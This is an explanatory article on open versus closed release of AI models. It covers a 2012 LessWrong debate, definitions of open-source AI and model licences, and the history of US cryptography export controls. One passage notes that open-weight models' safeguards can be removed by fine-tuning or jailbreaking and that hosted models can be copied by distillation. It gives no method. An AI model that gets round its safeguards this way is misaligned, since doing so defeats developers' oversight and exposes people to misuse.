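# Open or closed release of advanced AI software, and who favours keeping it closed

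## The prediction that armies and large companies would want AI closed

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can release its software openly, so that anyone may run, study and change it, or keep it closed and decide who uses it and on what terms. Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power and lets outsiders find faults. Supporters of closed development answer that some AI may be too dangerous to release to everyone, since a few recipients will be careless or hostile. Money and military advantage also affect the choice, because a technology is worth more to its owner while others lack it.

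People disagree about which of these motives lies behind most calls for closure. In 2012, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, predicted that armies and the largest companies would be the strongest advocates of closed AI. He cited as a precedent the US government's attempt to keep the public from having cryptography, the techniques that scramble messages so that only the intended reader can recover them.

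### The exchange

In 2012 Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, taught a course on start-ups at Stanford University. One session covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. On 7 June a pseudonymous LessWrong user, Dr_Manhattan, posted a link to notes from that session under the title *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*. The argument started over remarks by Scott Brown, a guest who was building an AI company. Brown expected things to work out, with large gains in a few areas and time for society to adjust after each. But he said AI developers should treat their work with the reverence they would give to building bombs or super-viruses.

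The first commenter doubted that anyone in the field did so, and hoped that researchers who saw signs of a breakthrough would stop, examine what they had and add safety features before going further. Above all, the commenter hoped that whoever made the key discoveries would not publish them in a form that more reckless groups could copy.

A second commenter replied, apparently Tim Tyler, who wrote essays and made videos about evolution and machine intelligence and favoured open-source AI. He expected "the military and megacorps" to be "the biggest advocates of closed source machine intelligence software", and wrote that the same thing had happened with cryptography. He thought such efforts were futile in the end but sometimes slowed progress, which helped people with early access reach their own goals.

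The first commenter objected that the reply missed the point, because the proposal was to hold off publishing altogether, which had nothing to do with open or closed source. Tyler disagreed. He answered that open source means publishing the code and allowing others to reuse it, so anyone who publishes no code is not doing open source. He also thought secrecy was a poor way to make software, because nobody trusts, works with or helps a secretive project. In his view, this is why much of the world's infrastructure runs on open-source software.

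His own examples count against that last argument. He named Google and Facebook as companies that do not publish even the machine-readable form of their main products, and neither had trouble finding users or engineers in 2012. Secrecy may well cripple a small project that depends on volunteers but do little harm to a company that can pay its staff and offer a free service. If so, secrecy mostly harms small developers, which gives some support to Tyler's guess about who would choose it.

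### Source code, binaries and weights

The argument used terms from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read and change. Another program translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that people can run but will struggle to read or alter. A patient and skilled outsider can still work out from the binary how the program does its job, which is called reverse engineering. A participant in the thread therefore argued against releasing only the binary, saying that this guarantees a leak, while publishing nothing leaves some chance of secrecy, though a slim one if many people know the secret.

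Google and Facebook avoid the problem through hosted access. The program stays on the company's computers, the user sends a request over the internet, and only the result comes back. Most people now use the leading AI models this way.

Today's models also contain weights, which nobody in the thread discussed. Weights are numbers, and a trained model often has many billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explains that weights hold what a model has learned and determine how it behaves, because they set how much importance it gives to each feature of its input. To train a model, a program shows it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

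The code that runs a finished model multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer. It can fit into a few thousand lines, and developers have already published similar code for much of it. A company that released only the weights could therefore let outsiders get the model working within hours, whereas the code alone would be of little use to them. The weights are also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, although training it may have occupied thousands of chips for months.

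Weights do not fit well into the old division between source code and binary. Like a binary, they run but cannot be understood by reading them. But people can still change what the model does by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. A user who wants a different program therefore needs far less from the original developer than Tyler assumed in the definition.

According to *Beyond the Binary*, developers cannot recall open weights, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request so that the model answers it despite being trained to refuse. A developer that offers only hosted access can at least close an account, watch for misuse and correct a fault for every user at once.

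Hosted access does not give complete secrecy either. An outsider can send a hosted model many questions, record the answers and train a second model to imitate them, a process called distillation. In its fullest form, the second model learns to match the probability that the first gives to every possible next word. Hosted services usually return little more than text, so outsiders train on the text and get a rougher copy. They never obtain the original weights, just as a reverse engineer seldom recovers the original source code, but they may get much of the ability at a fraction of the cost.

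### Two ways of favouring closure

Tyler's prediction does not specify what an advocate of closed AI wants. The advocate may be a developer that only wants to keep its own software a trade secret, which deprives the public of one product. Or the advocate may want to use law or pressure to take away other people's freedom to publish what they have made.

A company can keep its own software closed without trying to stop others from publishing theirs. Google runs its search engine on its own machines and publishes neither the source code nor a binary, but it has not asked for a law against publishing search software. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation, gives away a search library called Lucene that anyone can build on. Google has also released some source code of its own, including TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models.

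Governments can take the opposite position. An official who wants a licensing law for encryption software may have no software to sell or hide. In the cryptography precedent, the US government tried to control what other people could have. The precedent is therefore directly relevant to the wish to restrict what others release, and much less relevant to a company keeping its own models closed.

Few people in the AI debate ask for an outright ban on open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that a few people have proposed policies under which open-weight AI could not exist, but that they present its loss as collateral damage, without enthusiasm. Alexander is neutral, doubting that open weights will last but preferring to wait and see rather than spend political effort on a ban. A rule requiring developers to be able to switch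 off every copy of a model would be such a policy, because nobody can do that once strangers have the weights. It would restrict release whatever its supporters intended. A company whose own models are closed would lose nothing by backing the rule and might end up with fewer competitors. The stated purpose of a proposal is therefore a poor guide to which side its backers are on, and its effect on those who publish weights matters more.

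### What would count for and against

Tyler's replies contain four claims: a definition, a forecast, a historical precedent and a judgement about results. They do not stand or fall together.

His definition of "open", publishing code and allowing its reuse, is a matter of usage, so it should be judged by whether it separates the cases people care about. It worked for the software of 2012. When Oracle acquired the office suite OpenOffice.org, developers who distrusted the new owner copied the code and carried on under the name LibreOffice, as the licence allowed. The definition would also work for AI if a published model came with everything a user needs to do the same. It would need repair if developers commonly published weights but withheld the training code and data, or attached conditions on use, and people still called the result open. The first commenter also had a point here, since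 a laboratory can publish a research idea while withholding the code, the working system or both. In the following years, researchers at companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu often presented results at conferences but released the accompanying code only some of the time.

The prediction is that armies and the biggest companies will want AI closed more than anyone else does, so a list of large companies with closed models is weak evidence for it. In a video essay about who would build machine superintelligence, Tyler pointed to intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency, to search companies and to investment managers, largely because they had the biggest computers. If only organisations like these can build advanced AI, only they will have any to keep closed. A fair test has to compare large developers with small ones, look for differences among the large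 ones, and include people who build no AI.

The forecast would gain support if armed forces, intelligence agencies and large companies wrote or lobbied for limits on what others may release, while small developers and independent researchers opposed them. It would lose support if large companies published weights because free models help them sell something else, if armed forces preferred models they can run on their own machines without depending on a supplier, or if people mainly concerned with safety pressed harder for limits than any company did. The thread already contained an example of the last case, since the person arguing for secrecy was the first commenter, who was worried about reckless copying.

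Organisations' statements about themselves need dates, because their positions change. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* reproduces part of the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Elon Musk and Sam Altman about founding OpenAI. Asked whether its work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected so, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of by "just Google". Altman shared Tyler's suspicion of large companies. OpenAI has since become a large company and does not release the weights of its leading models.

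Tyler offered cryptography as proof that the pattern had occurred before, but he mentioned only the government. The precedent supports the whole forecast only if large companies sided with the government. If they fought the restrictions, it supports the part about armies and agencies but counts against the part about companies. In a later discussion of *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, a commenter said the government had delayed public access to cryptography in order to benefit from it. The commenter wondered whether it was doing the same to AI through intellectual property law and secrecy orders, which let the US government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. A delay can help an agency without having been designed to, so evidence of motive would have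 to come from what officials wrote and did at the time.

The claim about results combines three propositions: restrictions eventually fail, they slow the spread of the technology in the meantime, and the delay benefits those who already have the technology. Each could be false while the others hold. The first would be false if a restriction kept a technology scarce permanently, the second if the technology spread just as quickly in countries without the restriction, and the third if the delay mainly hurt the restricting country's own companies, for instance by sending their customers abroad. "Futile" is also a doubtful word for a policy that achieves a useful delay. An agency that wants to read other people's messages for ten more years has succeeded if it can do so, even if everyone has strong encryption after that.

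The head start in AI can at least be measured. Alexander put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and wrote that the gap had held for several years and would probably persist. Because this lead comes mostly from companies keeping their own weights private, it does not by itself show that restrictions on others slow anyone down. Showing that would require comparing how fast open models advanced with and without a given restriction.

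## What counts as open source, and where AI models fit

Tyler defined open source as publishing the code and allowing others to reuse it. By 2012 programmers had argued about both for decades, and two organisations had already written stricter definitions with ordinary programs in mind. An AI model has more parts than a program, and its developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private.

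### Two definitions for ordinary software

The older definition comes from the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms. Users may run the program for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change it (freedom 1), pass on copies (freedom 2) and pass on their changed versions (freedom 3). "Free" refers to liberty, so a seller may charge for copies, but no one may exclude commercial users.

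Freedoms 1 and 3 require source code, which the foundation defines as the form of a program that developers prefer to work on when they change it. Code that a developer has scrambled before posting therefore doesn't count as source code. Even if the licence permits changes, the foundation considers the copy of a program on a device nonfree if the device runs the manufacturer's own version but rejects the buyer's modified one.

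The second definition is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). The initiative is a non-profit that also reviews and approves licences. The definition's drafters adapted its ten criteria from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and it reached its current wording in 2007. Developers must supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and must let others distribute altered versions. They may not charge a royalty on redistribution, discriminate against any person or group, or bar the program from any field of activity, such as business or genetic research. The two organisations disagree about philosophy, but the foundation accepts that nearly all open source programs are also free software.

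Tyler's phrase about reuse didn't specify who may reuse the code or for what purpose. A licence that lets only students use a program, or everyone except armed forces, allows some reuse but doesn't meet either formal definition. Any open source licence must therefore give the armies and megacorps in the forecast the same terms as everyone else. Open release could end their lead over others, but they would still have access themselves.

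The foundation applies the same principle to governments. A free licence may not require users to obey export rules, although US rules generally exempt software that is already public.

### Why each half needs the other

Publishing code without a licence lets people read it and do little else. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that copyright law gives a program's author exclusive control over copying, changing and distributing it from the moment it is written, whether or not the author wants that control.

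Many companies release software in ways that are neither fully open nor fully closed. Epic Games shows the source code of Unreal Engine, the software behind many video games, to anyone who accepts its terms, but it collects a royalty from successful games and restricts who else may receive the code. Unreal Engine might count as open source under Tyler's wording, since Epic allows reuse, but it meets neither formal definition.

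Permission to modify a program is of little use without its source code. Adobe lets anyone run Acrobat Reader, its program for viewing documents, for free, but gives out only the binary. A user who dislikes something it does has to wait for Adobe to change it. Even if Adobe allowed modification, editing machine instructions by hand would be slow, and the next release would undo the changes.

Hosted services are harder to classify because a company can alter an open source library and run the result on its own servers without distributing a copy. The Free Software Foundation partly protects this practice, since it holds that users must be free to make private changes without telling anyone. It also accepts licences that require anyone who puts a changed version into public use to release the source code to its users, and some projects choose such a licence for that reason. The Lucene search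 library does not have one, so a company can build a search service on it without giving the service's users any source code to study, although the library itself stays open.

### What a model consists of

Unlike in an ordinary program, "the code" in an AI model can mean at least two things. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it. Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma and debated these questions with Stallman in the 1980s, thinks the code that built a model matters more for understanding it, and that companies are withdrawing that code fastest.

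The full set of parts begins with the training data, which is the text, images and other material the model learned from. Training code cleans and filters that material, then produces the model's weights by adjusting them according to settings the developers choose. Running code, also called inference or deployment code, arranges the weights in the right structure and uses them to turn an input into an output. Documentation describes these parts and the model's intended uses and known faults.

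A user without the weights must either pay for hosted access or train a new model from scratch. The code for running a model is much easier to replace, and most developers make their models work with widely used public programs. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes instructions for running its Kimi K3 model with several of them.

Users who lack the training data can still run a model and adapt it. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes fine-tuning methods that adapt a general model to a specialised task within hours on one powerful chip. But these users cannot find out which sources the model learned from, check the material for bias or judge whether the developer used copyrighted work unlawfully. They also cannot tell whether the training data included the questions in a public test. If it did, a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

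Without the training code, outsiders who have a complete copy of the data must still guess how the developer filtered it and in what order it was used in training. They can fine-tune the model with their own tools, but they cannot reproduce the original training. Missing documentation matters least to experts, who can work out much of what it would have covered by testing the model, which a hospital or a small firm probably cannot do.

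Even someone who has every part of a model needs hardware powerful enough to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that it needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and more for heavy use. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, classes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have a copy. Smaller models avoid this problem. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small fits on a single chip.

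### The dispute over training data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, people must be able to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. To do so, they need the preferred form for making changes, which the definition divides into three parts.

- **Code**: the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it, under a licence that the Initiative has approved.
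- **Parameters**: the weights and other settings, under approved terms. Developers might add copies saved partway through training.
- **Data information**: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and say where others can obtain the rest, if necessary for a fee.

The same conditions apply to anyone who calls weights alone "open source". A developer who publishes only the weights and the code to run them does not meet those conditions, however permissive the licence.

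The third requirement divided the people who had most wanted a definition, because it covers information about the data but not necessarily the data itself. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative gives a practical reason for not requiring the data. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, the public domain differs from country to country, and developers may legally train on material that they may not legally share. If open source AI had to publish all its data, developers could train it only on openly licensed data, which would limit it to a tiny niche. With a detailed description of the data, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

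The other reason is conceptual. Programmers write the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and anyone can reliably rebuild its binary from the source code. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour that way, and even its creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly. An article from All Things Open similarly argues that source code gives explicit instructions, whereas data influences a model only through patterns.

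Critics say this gets the comparison backwards. A proposal on the Initiative's own forum, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, describes a model as the output of source code applied to "source data", so withholding the data means withholding half of the source. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* reports objections to the categories of "obtainable" and "unshareable" data in particular. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget for *A legal minefield* (2026) that strong arguments remain for treating training data as equivalent to source code. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, replied in the same article that such a strict rule would effectively prevent open distribution, because developers often cannot share the data they use.

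Both camps can appeal to the Free Software Foundation's test, which defines source code as whatever developers themselves change. Developers can fine-tune a finished model's weights to give it a friendlier tone or teach it a company's vocabulary without needing the original data, but they go back to the data if they want the model never to have learned something.

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, removed cybersecurity material from its training data to limit misuse, and that the model then solved 81% of a set of hard hacking problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Outsiders can fine-tune the released weights to strengthen or weaken the model's hacking ability, but they cannot repeat the developers' edit to the training data or inspect what the developers removed.

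The critics are therefore right about deep changes and study, and the Initiative is right about the changes most users make. The point about unrepeatable training runs is weaker than it looks, because people can learn a good deal by reading a dataset without reproducing the model trained on it.

The definition requires developers to describe their data and list the public sources. In its explanation of this rule, the Open Source Initiative goes further, saying that data anyone may lawfully copy and reshare "must be shared".

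Governments came closest to producing a revision. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding document that sorts AI releases into four tiers. The highest, Open Source AI with Open Data, requires the weights, the code for running and training the model, and the full training data. Open Source AI allows gaps in the data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible, and the developer must then supply detailed information about the missing data. Open Weights AI requires only the weights and the code for running the model, under an open source licence. Weights Available AI has a licence that restricts who may use the model, where, or for what purpose.

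Staff of the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the text over three months. The organisation acknowledges that the ministers allowed narrower exceptions for unpublished data than its own definition does. This change favoured the critics, because a developer that could lawfully publish its data but chooses only to describe it does not meet the ministers' standard.

### The licences that developers use

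Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with two conditions, according to Metro Libre. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with the developer. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name in its interface.

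The published licence for the earlier Kimi K3 gives a detailed example of such clauses. Moonshot AI counts the combined revenue of a company and all its affiliates over any 12 consecutive months. A hosting company above the limit needs the agreement before any commercial use of the model, even uses unrelated to hosting, but purely internal use is exempt. The terms have tightened since the Kimi K2 licence of July 2025, which was the short, very permissive MIT licence with only the rule about displaying the name added (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

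These terms leave individuals, universities and most companies almost unrestricted. They still fail the formal tests, because an open source licence may not discriminate between groups of users or lines of business. The clause on hosting also matters more than its narrow wording suggests, because few people can run a model of this size themselves. Most will reach it through a hosting company, and the larger hosting companies need permission.

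American developers set similar conditions. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December 2026. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution if users follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) adds that large companies selling access to AI models need a separate agreement above the same $20 million threshold, and that Amazon has published neither the training data nor the training code. According to TechTarget, Meta's licence for its Llama models went further by forbidding the use of Llama to train competing models.

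Other developers attach no such limits. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, and AI Central lists Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, another standard open source licence. None of these developers released their training data. A developer's size and nationality therefore do not determine its choice of licence, and commercial reasons explain much of it.

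It is uncertain how far these terms are binding. Open source licences rely on copyright, and courts may decide that nobody can own copyright in weights, since no person wrote the numbers. Dolan told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point". The software industry analyst firm RedMonk observes in *open weight models* (2026) that companies usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service and not as copyright infringement, which fits this doubt. If weights can't be copyrighted, restrictions such as Amazon's would bind people who accepted them as a contract, but might not bind someone who got the file from a third party. The second half of Tyler's definition would then matter less for weights than for programs, because the developer could forbid less.

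The Linux Foundation (2026) has tried to remove the uncertainty with OpenMDW-1.1, a licence that covers weights, data, code and documentation together. It grants patent, database and trade secret rights as well as copyright, so a user need not know which kind of right applies. Nvidia adopted the licence for several families of models. Dolan submitted it to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August (*For Approval*, 2026). In the thread that followed, Fontana urged the Initiative not to judge it by a looser standard for AI licences.

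The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about half of the AI models in one survey had no licence, which leaves users unable to tell what the developer permits.

Almost no prominent models are fully open source. RedMonk (2026) surveyed 68 models in May and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available, 20 as Open Weights and none as Open Source AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's September report counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires.

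Volunteers who tested the Open Source Initiative's definition found that five models or model families met it, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, T5 from Google and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The Initiative treats these results as a test of the definition, not as certification of the models.

### Hard cases

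The table applies Tyler's 2012 wording and the formal definitions to seven kinds of release, from the least open to the most.

| Case | What outsiders get | Tyler's wording | Formal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research kept entirely secret | Nothing | Closed | Closed |
| Free binary, such as Acrobat Reader | A program they can run but not readily change | Closed, since there is no code | Neither free software nor open source |
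| Hosted service built on open code | Results over the internet, and the original library if they download it separately | The library is open and the service is closed | Same result |
| Readable code with limits on reuse, such as Unreal Engine | Code they can read, and reuse on the owner's terms | Unclear, since some reuse is allowed | Not open source |
| Weights with use limits, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | A model they can run and adapt, subject to conditions | Unclear, since weights are not code and reuse has limits | Weights Available AI in the G7 tiers; not open source |
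| Weights under the MIT licence, such as GLM-5 | The same, without use limits | Open for the running code, with nothing settled about the weights | Open Weights AI in the G7 tiers; not open source AI |
| Fully published model, such as OLMo | Weights, training data, training code and evaluation methods | Open | Open source AI |

Tyler was right about the first row in 2012, since every definition here counts unpublished work as closed. But none of the definitions covers the spread of ideas, which was the first commenter's concern.

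### Where open weights part from the 2012 definition

Tyler's wording still works for the cases at both ends of the table, but it fails in the middle because it mentions only code. Read literally, it would count a company as open if the company published the code for running its model under the MIT licence but kept the weights private, even though outsiders couldn't run the model. The Free Software Foundation's older phrase, the form that developers prefer to change, suits AI better because it doesn't name a particular kind of file.

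By that standard, open weights give users most of freedom 0, the freedom to run the software for any purpose, and much of the right to modify it. Under a permissive licence, users can also share the model. They mostly lack the ability to study it, which is why Siegel describes such models as "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain".

Open weights also do not allow as complete a break as the one that produced LibreOffice, whose founders had everything the original programmers had. People dissatisfied with the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep the current model and fine-tune it indefinitely, but they lack the data and the method to train its successor the same way. OLMo's users could do so if they found the computing power. Users of open weights also cannot rely on the developer to publish its next model. Siegel calls this kind of openness a favour that its owner can withdraw. Meta,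 for example, released the weights of its Llama models but kept the later Muse Spark closed, and as of early September 2026 it had not kept a promise to open that model, according to RedMonk.

What counts as open affects the forecast about armies and large companies. If only open source AI in the strict sense counts, nearly every large developer is closed, including Amazon and the makers of Kimi, and the forecast about companies comes true almost by definition. Downloadable weights are a more useful dividing line, because a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up control of the model. Large companies differ on whether to do that, whereas nearly all of them keep their training data and methods to themselves.

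## The US attempt to restrict cryptography: who wanted it and who opposed it

The American dispute over cryptography, which Tyler uses as a precedent, lasted from about 1975 to 2000 and involved the government, large and small companies, universities and campaigners. In the 1970s officials worried about what researchers might publish, but by the 1990s they worried mainly about the products that companies sold abroad.

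### Why key length matters

Encryption relies on a fixed method and a secret number called the key, which the recipient needs to unscramble the message. The method can be public as long as the key stays secret. If the method has no flaw, outsiders have to try one key after another, and each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion, and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

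Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years, although an intelligence agency could build much faster machines. A 128-bit key would have taken a billion such computers together about 26 million billion years. A legal limit on key length can therefore leave messages safe from a casual snoop but readable by a government.

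### Pressure on researchers, 1975 to 1982

Governments and armed forces once bought nearly all cryptographic equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the US Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had little competition at home.

The US government's hold on cryptography weakened in the 1970s. IBM designed an encryption method that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses came to rely on. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. In their system, each person has a pair of linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key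 can unlock it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised a practical version, called RSA.

IBM cooperated with the NSA over DES. According to declassified documents described by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. An eavesdropper then had only 1/256 as many keys to try as with 64 bits. IBM also agreed not to discuss publicly some of what it had learned while the agency tested the design. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard, but he later acknowledged that the aim had been to protect companies from their competitors, not from a country determined to break the code.

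The NSA could not bargain with the academics in the same way, because they had no product to sell to it. It considered the Diffie-Hellman technique classified, although it accepted that the inventors had never seen secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing articles on encryption could break federal arms export rules. The institute, a professional society, had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on related research. Reporters from the magazine *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein's (1982) account for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a Senate committee concluded that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative, and Inman denied any attempt at suppression.

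The letter still affected how the research was presented. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal but advised against letting students present the work, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. At the symposium in October, Hellman spoke while the two students who had helped with the research stood on the stage. The government took no action.

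When George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the US Patent Office responded with a secrecy order under a 1951 law. He could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for disclosing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason or time limit and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. The office withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests in the press.

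The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal sponsor of basic science. In 1980 it objected that publishing the likely results of projects by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the projects itself. Adleman feared that NSA money would make his work classified and insisted on an NSF grant. The NSF agreed on condition that it could review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it objected more to being compelled than to the agency reading them.

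Inman first sought a law that would control cryptographic research much as the Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear secrets. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to loosen Pentagon control over matters affecting academic freedom.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a committee, which rejected compulsory review of cryptography papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended instead that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA while submitting them to journals. Authors could ignore the agency's advice or take a disagreement to a panel of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director. Davida was the only committee member to dissent,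 arguing that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA, which had raised concerns about two and resolved them with the authors. The agency still worried that a paper with a major breakthrough might slip past it. The arrangement lasted about a decade.

### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

The government had more success restricting products. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department kept a list of munitions that nobody could export without a licence, and it took the NSA's advice on cryptography. The list included tanks and radar, as well as software that could keep information confidential. It made little difference whether the buyer was military or civilian.

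This classification was awkward for ordinary trade. Diffie and Landau explain that the State Department had to approve each licence individually, which could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to identify the final customer. Software companies often sold through dealers who did not know who the customers were or would not say. Officials also had no duty to consider whether a refusal would achieve anything, so they could block a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

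In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, the company that sold the MIT inventors' system, to give quick export approval to products that used approved methods with keys of up to 40 bits. Both approved methods were trade secrets of the company, so the first general concession to industry favoured closed software. The deal didn't give the NSA everything it wanted. An agency that scans huge numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one, and widespread use of even weak encryption would make this much harder.

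The export limit also affected Americans. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and security works best when programmers design it into a product from the start. A company could either make two versions or sell the weak one everywhere. Netscape offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad, but many companies saw too little demand for security at home to justify the expense of a second version. The limit hurt large exporters, which gave them a strong reason to fight it.

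### The Clipper chip and key escrow

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a voluntary programme with industry to make telephone calls more secure while meeting the needs of the police (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993). Its main component was the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key and a classified method that the NSA had designed.

The scheme relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can read messages. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts, giving one to each of two federal agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent the other phone a short block of data containing the temporary key for that call, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority to listen could identify the chip from this block, obtain both parts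 of its permanent key and recover the temporary one. Neither agency could recover a key alone, but users had to trust both agencies and a method they could not inspect.

The government tried to create a market for the chip. Under a directive reproduced by the White House (1993), the Attorney General was to buy encryption devices with money from confiscated property. In February 1994 the White House (1994) announced that companies could export products containing the chip to most countries. Companies could therefore export an 80-bit product with escrow more easily than a 56-bit product without it.

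Officials persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead of DES in a telephone scrambler it was preparing to sell. Most other companies opposed the plan, and RSA Data Security, which had made the 40-bit deal a year earlier, campaigned against the chip. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility demanded a public debate on the day of the announcement (Banisar, *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*, 1993). In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few customers bought Clipper products.

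### PGP and the printed source code

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which combined public-key cryptography with other well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies of the program and its source code soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether this was illegal export, and prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging Zimmermann.

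Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government never challenged the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects printed works from censorship. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book helps explain why the investigation ended. This is plausible, but the grand jury gave no reason.

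RSA Data Security, which controlled the patent on the public-key method in PGP, also accused Zimmermann of infringing it. At the time, the company was lobbying for looser export rules. It wanted to sell its own encryption freely, but it did not want others to give the same method away. Because its objection rested on the patent, the company would also have objected to a closed program that used the method without a licence.

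### What the courts decided

Philip Karn, an engineer, was one of three people who sued over the US government's different treatment of printed and electronic code. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether it restricted the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code for several strong ciphers. The department ruled that anyone could export the book, but that a diskette containing the same code was a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn mocked this distinction on the grounds that foreigners could type in the code from the book.

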